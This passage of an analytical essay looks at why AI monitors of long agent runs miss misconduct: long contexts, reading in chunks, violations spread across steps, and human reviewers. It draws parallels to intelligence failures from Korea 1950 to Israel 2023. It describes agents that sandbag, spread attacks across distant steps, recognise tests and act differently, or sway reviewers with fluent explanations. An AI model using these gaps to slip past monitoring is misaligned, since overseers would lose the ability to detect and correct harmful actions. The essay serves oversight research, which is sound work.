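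Tests of that sort are easier than monitoring. *Context Rot* (2025), a study of 18 models by Chroma, a company that works on retrieval for AI applications, kept the question and answer the same and changed only the amount of other text. The models did worse as the text got longer, and their performance fell faster when the question had less in common with the passage that answered it. Even one similar but wrong passage lowered their scores. A monitor's question, roughly "did the agent do anything harmful?", shares almost no words with a command that creates an account, and a long coding session is full of similar commands that are harmless. Chroma found no notable effect of position in its sentence-finding test, whereas Martin and Roger found a large one. The difference may come from the task or from the models, since Chroma's were from 2025 or earlier.

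The experiment with pieces is limited because it used one small model and because the agents in most of the bad runs had been told to misbehave. The researchers think pieces worked best where the evidence was all in one stretch of the transcript, but they didn't measure that.

They also had luck with false alarms. The monitor that read in pieces raised none on the honest transcripts, but taking the highest of many scores normally produces more of them. The migration's 1,500 calls and their results would make 3,000 messages, or 150 pieces. If each piece of an honest run had a 1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one would be

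1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78

A company that reads each run in pieces has to set its threshold by the number of false alarms per run, and at that stricter threshold it will miss some of the cases that it would otherwise have caught by reading in pieces.

### Harm that no single step contains

The more basic problem is that a monitor can't link two steps if it never sees them together. At 20 messages a piece, the migration's five odd steps, each of which has a sensible explanation, fall into five different pieces. Even if the five together would raise the odds of misconduct 32-fold, the highest single score reflects only one of them. Letting neighbouring pieces overlap helps with steps just either side of a cut, but not with steps as far apart as those in hours 11 and 43.

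Adding up the scores instead of taking the highest would let weak clues accumulate, but a long honest run could then score higher than a short dishonest one unless the monitor also counts reassuring steps.

Some violations exist only across several steps. Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, give the example of a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 at a time without approval and up to $250 a day. It makes three purchases of $90 in one day, each within the $100 limit, but the total of $270 exceeds the daily limit. A monitor that checks one purchase at a time would pass all three even if it never made a mistake, because no single purchase breaks the policy.

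Kurady and colleagues describe other cases that need a different kind of memory. An insurer must refer any customer with more than $250,000 in past losses to a manager. The first document shows $210,000, so the only check passes, and then a second document adds $75,000. The system has to repeat the check at the end. In another case, any application with three or more problems must go to someone more senior. One program finds four problems. Others then decide that two locations are the same, that one loss is a duplicate, and that an error in the floor area is too small to matter. Each decision is reasonable and within that program's authority, but the final check counts only one problem and sends the application through.

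In this last case, a monitor that reads only the latest version of the record gets the wrong answer, however much of it the monitor reads. It has to go back to the original documents and count again. Kurady and colleagues propose a system that does this. Their examples are invented, and the agents in them are not malicious. The purchasing case is also easy to fix once somebody has thought of it, since a single running total is enough.

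Giving the monitor the whole trajectory supplies the connections it lacks when it reads in pieces, but it tends to overlook them. The ordinary monitors in *Paranoid Monitors* had every payment in view and still failed to put them together.

Something between the two seems to work better. Xu cites a study by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland of attacks spread over several changes to a program's code. A monitor that tracked links between suspicious changes did substantially better than monitors that just saw more of the history. Combined with other monitors, it reduced the share of gradual attacks that got through from 93% to 47%. The results in *Write Once, Check Many* fit this fairly well, since adding the full log to a ledger lowered accuracy on two sets of rules and helped only with computer use.

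For the migration, the equivalent would be a note carried from piece to piece, listing the accounts the agent has created, the places it has copied data to and the connections it has opened. At hour 43, the monitor would then see the second account among a few dozen other facts instead of among two million tokens.

### The handicappers

People have a related weakness. Richards Heuer, who spent much of his career at the CIA, devoted a chapter of *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) to whether analysts really need more information. His main example is an experiment that the psychologist Paul Slovic described in an unpublished 1973 paper.

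Slovic studied eight experienced horse-race handicappers, who predict results from horses' past performance. Each handicapper ranked the usefulness of 88 items from a typical form chart, such as the weight a horse would carry and how often it had won. They then predicted the leading horses in 40 past races, with the names removed. They predicted each race four times, first with the 5 items they considered most useful, then with 10, 20 and 40, and said each time how confident they were.

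On average, the eight were no more accurate with 40 items than with 5. Two improved, three got worse and three stayed about the same. But all eight became steadily more confident. Their confidence roughly matched their accuracy with 5 items, but by 40 they were clearly overconfident.

Forty races per person make the individual results steadier, but we can't infer much about other handicappers from only eight people, let alone about intelligence analysts. Heuer found the same pattern in a study of 32 psychologists who read a case file in four instalments and answered 25 questions about the person after each one. Their confidence rose strongly, but their accuracy barely improved. This makes it less likely that Slovic's result was a fluke specific to his eight handicappers.

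The order of the information is a bigger limitation here. Each handicapper got the items he thought most useful first, so he considered everything after the fifth less useful. The experiment therefore shows that experts who already know what matters gain little from the rest, whereas a monitor at hour 11 lacks that knowledge. If Slovic had handed out the items at random, the step from 5 to 40 would probably have helped more.

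Heuer thought some new information was useful. He distinguished more detail about something the analyst has already considered from a change in one of the facts the judgement depends on. A handicapper who learns that a horse will carry less weight than he assumed has good reason to change his prediction. In the migration, the record of the agent editing its 400th file only adds detail, while a line showing that the new outside address doesn't belong to the software supplier would change a fact the monitor's judgement depends on.

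The comparison with language models is imperfect. Unlike Martin and Roger's monitors, Slovic's handicappers didn't get worse on average. Their extra items were also facts about the race, while the monitors' extra text was about something else. The comparison may be more useful on the question of confidence. Nothing in these studies supports trusting a verdict more because the monitor has read the entire run, though a company might reasonably do so.

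### A short working memory and a full archive

A monitor often does worse with more in its working memory. The evidence is strongest for long stretches of unrelated text and for monitors with a vague question. It supports giving the judge a short record, telling it what to check, and carrying facts forward so that it can connect distant steps. It doesn't support a particular length. Even the migration's 60,000-token ledger would be twice the length at which the monitors in *Paranoid Monitors* began to confuse honest and dishonest runs. Monitors may handle a ledger better than a padded transcript because it is denser, but it would be safer to have the monitor ask one specific question at a time or read only the lines about one account or table.

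The experiments here changed what the monitor read without deleting anything, so they give no reason to store less. In Martin and Roger's tests, the dangerous commands were already in the transcripts, and monitors found more of them by rereading the same text at a better moment. Similarly, a model reading transcripts in pieces caught sandbagging it had missed when reading them whole. A company that still has the text can correct misses like these later.

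It is still unclear how much a monitor gains from a long record of the same job, which is what it would have in practice. To find out, researchers would need long runs from real work, some with all the evidence in one place and some with it spread across steps many hours apart. They would lengthen half of the runs with earlier work from the same job and half with unrelated sessions. The same model would read each run as a whole, in separate pieces, and in pieces with notes carried forward, using the same instructions and about the same number of total tokens. It should be a current model with a context window large enough to hold a whole run.

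The researchers would have to hold false alarms at the same rate for every method, say 1% of whole runs, or reading in pieces would get credit for raising more alarms. With 1,000 honest runs, that means about ten false alarms per method, give or take three. With far fewer runs, the comparison would be mostly noise. The most important case is the one with distant steps and related work. If the model does best there by reading the whole run, the big windows are worth the expense, at least for questions of that kind. If the notes do as well, there is little reason to give a monitor a million tokens at once, and researchers could study what the notes should contain.

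## Whether warnings are missed through lost information or fixed beliefs

A monitor can have the right facts and still reach the wrong conclusion. Many scholars of surprise attack think somebody in government nearly always had the evidence on file, but analysts misread it or leaders declined to act on it. If AI oversight fails in the same way, a company could give its monitors a perfect memory and still miss most of what it is looking for.

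### Betts and Dahl

The political scientist Richard Betts wrote the best-known version of this argument in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978). He holds that reorganising the agencies can't prevent intelligence failures, because the evidence is ambiguous and the reforms that follow each failure don't last. He blames the major failures mainly on the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates, and much less on analysts missing the relevant data.

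Betts also expected little from the usual remedies, such as assuming the worst or appointing a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view. These remedies either take more time than leaders have or create new problems. An agency that always assumes the worst will soon have a long record of false alarms. Betts recalled that even as a junior member of the National Security Council staff, he never had time to read all the relevant analyses. He also pointed out that the United States already had a counterpart to each of the main reforms proposed for Israel after the 1973 war, and American intelligence had missed that war too.

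The word "inevitable" in his subtitle means that some failures will happen under any system, but it doesn't specify how many. A company that halves the number of cases it misses has achieved a lot, even if it can never reach zero.

Erik Dahl, another political scientist, replied in a 2013 book that compared failures with successes, including the American victory at Midway in 1942 and foiled terrorist plots. He concluded that connecting scattered signals into a broad warning seldom helps, and that prevention needs intelligence precise enough to act on and leaders who are willing to listen. Before Midway, American codebreakers worked out where the Japanese fleet would strike and roughly when, and the admiral in command believed them.

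If an AI monitor reports a suspicion score of 0.7, it is giving a broad warning. For a more precise warning, it might report that the address from hour 43 of the billing migration doesn't belong to the software supplier, and that the account from hour 11 can read the customer table. The reviewer can check both claims in a few minutes. But the monitor can make the second claim only if it can still find out what happened at hour 11, so memory matters more in Dahl's argument than in Betts's.

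### Five places where information can stop

*The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) describes warning using a chain of steps devised by Thomas Mahnken. An intelligence service observes an enemy's action or fails to, analysts interpret it correctly or incorrectly, leaders act or don't, and their response helps or doesn't. The chain has no step for memory, since whatever the service collects goes straight to an analyst. A monitor of long agent runs needs two more steps, because it may drop an observation or store it where nobody finds it. Leaving aside whether the response helps, information can stop in five places.

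| Where the information stopped | Example from the migration |
|---|---|
| Never collected | Nobody recorded the change to the invoice module's logging |
| Dropped | A summary left out the second account, and the company deleted the original |
| Kept but not found | The archive contains the account, but nothing sends the monitor back to it |
| Seen but explained away | The monitor has all five odd steps and accepts all five explanations |
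| Warned of but not acted on | The monitor raises a flag, and a human reviewer dismisses it or reads it too late |

A real surprise seldom fits in one row, because different pieces of evidence stop in different places.

### Korea, 1950

North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950. In late November, China surprised the United States again with a massive attack on the American-led forces advancing towards the Chinese border.

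According to Station HYPO's *Start of Korean War* (2025), American codebreakers had made no sustained effort to listen to North Korea before June because it was too low a priority for their few listening positions. But the CIA's *The Korean War Controversy* reports that the agency's analysts did notice tanks and heavy artillery massing along the border and civilians leaving the area. They warned that an invasion was possible but didn't give a date.

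Rose's *Two Strategic Intelligence Mistakes in Korea, 1950* (2001) blames the surprise of the North Korean invasion largely on a belief in Washington that Moscow controlled every communist state, so North Korea wouldn't attack unless the Soviet Union was ready for a much larger war. In *Commentary on "Two Strategic Intelligence Mistakes in Korea, 1950"*, Patton (2002), who had worked on the subject at the time, calls this account unbalanced and unfair to the analysts. The evidence could be hard to interpret even without a fixed belief. Citizendium's *Intelligence on the Korean War* reports that American intercepts had revealed large Soviet shipments of bandages and medicines to North Korea and Manchuria starting in February, but these made sense only after the invasion.

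By November, lack of information was no longer the main problem. On 12 October, the CIA told the White House it saw "no convincing indication" of Chinese intervention, LAist reports. South Korean troops captured a Chinese soldier on 25 October, and by 20 November, 84 Chinese soldiers had been captured in the Eighth Army's sector, according to the U.S. Army history of the war. Charles Willoughby, intelligence chief to the allied commander, General Douglas MacArthur, dismissed such prisoners as a few experts or advisers, according to Brookings' *Catastrophe on the Yalu*.

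Even so, on 15 November Willoughby's own staff ranked offensive operations first among the enemy's likely moves, according to a military history on Korean War Online. By then, according to the same site, the Chinese had fought briefly and disappeared from the field, and the lull restored the American commanders' confidence. The commanders went ahead with their advance. In an army thesis, *Chinese Communist Intervention in the Korean War*, Bremer concludes that MacArthur had accurate information about the Chinese forces and failed or refused to accept it.

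Grabo writes that analysts who used indicators forecast both attacks correctly. She quotes a newcomer to the field who told these analysts they couldn't have done a very good job, because no one believed them. Grabo had a stake in the method, so her claim needs some caution, but her account fits the November evidence well.

### Israel, 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Bar (2025), a former senior Israeli intelligence officer, writes in *Intelligence and the "Unknown Unknown"* that Israel had ample evidence that the two countries intended to attack but made it fit a theory known as the Concept. According to this theory, which Copple describes as an informal checklist, Egypt would not go to war until it could strike deep into Israel from the air and had enough Scud missiles to deter Israel from striking back.

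The head of Israeli military intelligence therefore watched Egypt's airfields for signs of a bombing campaign, but Egypt had given up that plan and meant to send its army across the Suez Canal. Egypt had held exercises near the canal every year since the late 1960s, so a build-up there in the autumn looked normal. About a week before the war, it mobilised four divisions of reservists, supposedly for the exercise, and then announced that 20,000 men were going home. A missing indicator is reassuring only if the enemy's actual plan would produce it, and the Concept assumed a plan that Egypt had dropped.

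An earlier false alarm had made things worse. In a note, Betts reports that Israeli commanders had thought war more likely in May 1973 than in October. When nothing happened in May, the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility, and he couldn't persuade his colleagues in October, when he was right. Mobilising the reserves also had risks, because it would hurt the economy and might encourage Egypt and Syria to prepare for war.

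This is the standard example of a government that explained away its evidence, but Israel also failed to collect some evidence. Bar mentions a wide range of intelligence capabilities that Israel chose not to activate until the war began. An agency that is sure no attack is coming has little reason to use its most sensitive sources.

### The United States, 2001

The attacks of 11 September 2001 are a clear example of recorded information that nobody found in time. According to the 2004 report of the commission that investigated them, the CIA learned in January 2000 that an al-Qaeda member, Khalid al-Mihdhar, had an American visa. By March it had a report that his associate Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. The CIA didn't get the two men onto the government's watchlist until late August 2001, and the FBI was still looking for them on 11 September, when they helped hijack the plane that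 hit the Pentagon.

The CIA therefore had the relevant facts in its files for well over a year. A system that automatically compared the names of known al-Qaeda members with visa and travel records might have prompted someone to act much sooner. An AI monitor could similarly search the archive for every action that involved the second service account.

But better files would have solved only part of the problem. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025), the government had made missile defence the centrepiece of its security policy and was not receptive to warnings about terrorist groups. Bar also points out that American agencies weren't collecting intelligence on the possible use of hijacked airliners as weapons. He calls this kind of event a fundamental surprise, because nobody had seriously considered the threat. A situational surprise, like the one in 1973, comes from a known threat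 that people thought unlikely at the time.

### Israel, 2023

Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 at first looked like a failure to collect intelligence. The New York Times reported later that month that Israeli intelligence had stopped listening to Hamas's handheld radios about a year earlier because it considered it a waste of effort. Nobody has publicly shown what the radios would have revealed. Hamas reportedly planned the attack over wired telephones, so the radios might have carried little about it.

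Before Hamas attacked on October 7, 2023, Israel had held a Hamas plan for such an attack, which Israel called Jericho Wall, for more than a year. In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, warned that a recent Hamas exercise had followed the plan closely. Officials dismissed the idea as "totally imaginative", and the plan reportedly never reached the country's top leaders. Earlier that year, there had also been a warning of an attack that didn't come.

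After 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a devil's advocate unit so that someone would always challenge the prevailing view. Its head reportedly issued four warnings in the three weeks before the October 2023 attack. Betts had argued in 1978 that such units wouldn't solve the problem.

The Israeli military's own inquiries, published in February 2025, mostly support the explanation of fixed beliefs. Commanders had assumed that Hamas would rather govern Gaza than fight a full-scale war. They had prepared for attackers to cross the border at eight points at most, but Hamas used more than sixty routes. The military was investigating itself, and the inquiries didn't examine the decisions of political leaders. A panel of former senior officers reviewed the inquiries in November 2025 and found several inadequate, but it concluded that the military had failed to give warning despite having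 exceptionally good intelligence.

### Beliefs that cause the gaps

In each of these surprises, someone had at least part of the evidence beforehand, which supports Betts. But historians are bound to find more evidence that was explained away than evidence that was lost, because they can show that an officer dismissed a report only if the report survives. An item that a clerk threw away in the spring of 1950 leaves little trace. The published cases therefore probably understate how much information agencies lost.

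The two diagnoses also overlap, because in each case a belief about the enemy seems to have shaped what people collected as well as how they read it. American beliefs about Moscow help explain why North Korea ranked so low, and Israel's belief that Egypt wouldn't attack gave it a reason to leave its best sources unused. Fifty years later, people who thought Hamas didn't want a war could easily decide that its radios weren't worth monitoring.

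A relevance filter builds in its designers' beliefs in the same way, so the judge may never see anything that contradicts them.

### Grades of success

A warning can also succeed in some respects and fail in others, to varying degrees. Ikani grades warnings separately on analysis (whether someone understood the threat in time), process (whether the warning reached the people who needed it) and politics (whether they took it seriously). Each dimension gets one of five grades: full success, near success, moderate success or failure, significant failure and complete failure. She applies this scale to three cases.

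| Case | Analysis | Process | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in Britain | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| Russian interference in the 2016 US election | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate |
| Russia's annexation of Crimea, as seen by the EU | Moderate | Near success | Significant failure |

In the American case, the intelligence agencies knew by 2015 that Russian hackers had broken into the Democratic Party's network. An FBI agent rang the party's switchboard to warn it, and the operator put him through to the general help desk. An employee who later spoke to him wasn't sure he worked for the FBI. The party took nine months to cooperate fully. A better analyst or a better archive would have made hardly any difference, because the analysis was right and the problem was getting the warning through.

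The warnings about Crimea got much further. The Polish and Swedish foreign ministers warned their European colleagues directly about the danger from Russia, but the colleagues discounted the warnings because they thought both men were habitually hostile to Russia. Although the American warnings in 2022 did not prevent Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Ikani counts them as a full success because American leaders received them in time, believed them and could consider what to do.

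Ikani assigned these grades herself from public records and chose the cases to illustrate the method, so other people might grade them differently. Her scheme is also rather coarse for questions about memory. An agency could get a poor grade for analysis whether it never collected the evidence or explained it away, although these failures need different remedies. But the grades are useful for AI oversight because a monitor that describes the problem correctly may still send its flag to the equivalent of a help desk.

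### What a better memory could fix

No memory can recover an event that nobody recorded, so only better logging can fix gaps in collection. A full archive keeps collected information from being dropped. When the system has kept information but can't find it, a ledger or a search by account and file should help a good deal.

A real failure at Anthropic involved the last two problems. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant only for internal use turned off both the blocking of dangerous requests and the logging of flags for about 50,000 people who had access through outside vendors. Because the system hadn't recorded which conversations were flagged, reviewers could find them only by going back to the raw transcripts.

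Memory can help less when someone has explained the evidence away, but it can do something. Suppose the monitor thinks each of the agent's five explanations in the migration has an 80% chance of being true, and that they are independent. The chance that all five are true is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

A monitor that records each explanation as fact when it arrives will behave as if that chance were 1. If it records the explanations as unconfirmed claims, it can detect at hour 43 that it is relying on five of them at once. One false explanation wouldn't prove that the agent is dishonest, but it would be a good reason to check the others.

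Studies of AI monitors contain examples of warnings missed through lost information and through fixed beliefs. The reader in *Write Once, Check Many* sometimes missed attacks even when the ledger contained the evidence, and at other times the evidence was missing from the ledger. *How does information access affect LLM monitors* found that monitors with less information often did better than monitors that saw all the reasoning and tool calls, so missing information can't explain why the monitors that saw everything missed more. In one test of detecting sabotage in coding tasks, the extract-and-evaluate method raised the detection rate by 16.8 percentage points over the next best method.

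When someone receives a warning and doesn't act on it, the most useful thing to store is their decision. If a reviewer dismisses a flag about the second account at hour 11, the note should include the reason. Whoever reviews the flag at hour 43 can then see that a colleague accepted the agent's claim about the tests without checking it.

### The people who read the flags

AI companies know much less about their human reviewers than about their monitors. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026) found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published anything about checking their own agents' transcripts after the event. Both test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts researchers construct to include the sort of harm a misaligned agent might do.

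Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how often the flags get past later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor caught every transcript that employees had independently flagged, but employees may notice only obvious cases, so the monitor could still miss subtler ones.

The chance that the whole system catches an attack is the product of the chances at each stage:

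P(caught) = P(flagged) × P(passes the filters | flagged) × P(reviewer escalates | passes)

With invented figures of 90%, 50% and 80%, the system would catch 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 36% of attacks, but the company could truthfully report a 90% detection rate for its monitor. GovAI wants companies to publish the figures for the later stages too, along with the share of activity they monitor and the time from attack to detection. It adds that the figures are informative only if the synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

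Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and that people review about 50 of them. Automated filters and summaries determine which 50. Anthropic has acknowledged that it didn't extensively evaluate the summarising and human review steps, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work. Pistillo and colleagues found no public test of the reviewers at either company.

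Speed matters as well. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. If an incident produced 5,000 flags, reviewers clearing 50 a week would need about 100 weeks, although a company would presumably find more reviewers in an emergency.

A reviewer may also adopt the agent's account of what it did. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people using an AI agent chose the option it had secretly been assigned to favour. Those people were making research decisions and weren't looking for misconduct, so reviewers may well be more sceptical. But a reviewer who gets a flag with a fluent explanation is in a similar position to the Israeli officers who had a good explanation for the troops by the canal.

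Outsiders could check some of this. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving independent evaluators the same access as employees, so they can check whether flags reach the right people and what happens next. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring in this way and found several vulnerabilities the company hadn't known about.

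### Where the comparison with intelligence breaks down

An AI company can record nearly everything its agent does through its tools, whereas American intelligence agencies in 1950 had no listening positions to spare for North Korea. Good logging should therefore remove most gaps in collection. A larger share of the remaining misses will come from people and models that fail to find, understand or act on what the company has already recorded. Fixed beliefs could therefore matter more as the records improve.

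A company can also test the explanation directly by running the agent again, whereas nobody could replay October 1973 without the Egyptian exercises. It can restore the migration to hour 10, give the agent a test system that clearly doesn't need a second account, and see whether the agent creates one anyway. The company would need the same model, a faithful copy of the environment, and many repeats, because an agent doesn't behave identically each time. Models are also getting better at recognising tests and behaving differently in them, as Pistillo and colleagues point out, so a rerun in which the agent doesn't create the account is weaker evidence than one in which it does.

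The third advantage is that a company sees many similar runs, whereas Israeli analysts had only a few wars with Egypt to learn from. If 40 of the company's last 100 migrations involved a second account, the one at hour 11 means very little, but if only one did, it deserves a closer look. The comparison can mislead if the same model did all 100 migrations, because a fault they share will look normal, as the yearly exercises did. A monitor built on a similar model may also fail to notice the fault.

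Acting on a warning about an agent is also usually less disruptive than acting on a military warning. Pausing a database migration for an hour causes far less upheaval than mobilising an army, and it is unlikely to provoke anyone. A company can therefore investigate at a much lower level of suspicion, provided that false alarms aren't so frequent that its reviewers stop taking warnings seriously.

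### Finding the cause of each miss

Researchers could measure how much each stopping point matters by repairing one at a time. They would put several hundred runs with planted misconduct and as many honest ones through a complete oversight system, including its human reviewers. For each run with misconduct that the system missed, they would then try four repairs:

- restore any relevant steps that the filter dropped
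- point the monitor to the relevant steps in the archive
- remove the agent's explanations and leave only its actions
- send the case to a new reviewer with the relevant steps attached

If restoring dropped steps fixed 60% of the misses and removing the explanations fixed 10%, lost information would be the bigger problem in that system. The opposite result would support Betts. Some misses would need two repairs, so the researchers should also test repairs together. They would have to make equivalent changes to the honest runs, because pointing a monitor towards five odd steps will probably make it flag more honest agents too.

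Testing the reviewers would take longest. Pistillo and colleagues suggest mixing cases with planted flaws into the reviewers' ordinary work, as American airport security does when it adds false images of weapons to screeners' X-ray displays. The planted cases would have to be rare, since people behave differently when they suspect a test. Suppose a company compared reviewers who see the agent's explanation with reviewers who don't. It would need about 390 planted cases in each group to distinguish a catch rate of 50% from one of 60%. If it added five planted cases a week to the 50 cases that Anthropic's staff already read, the test would take about three years.
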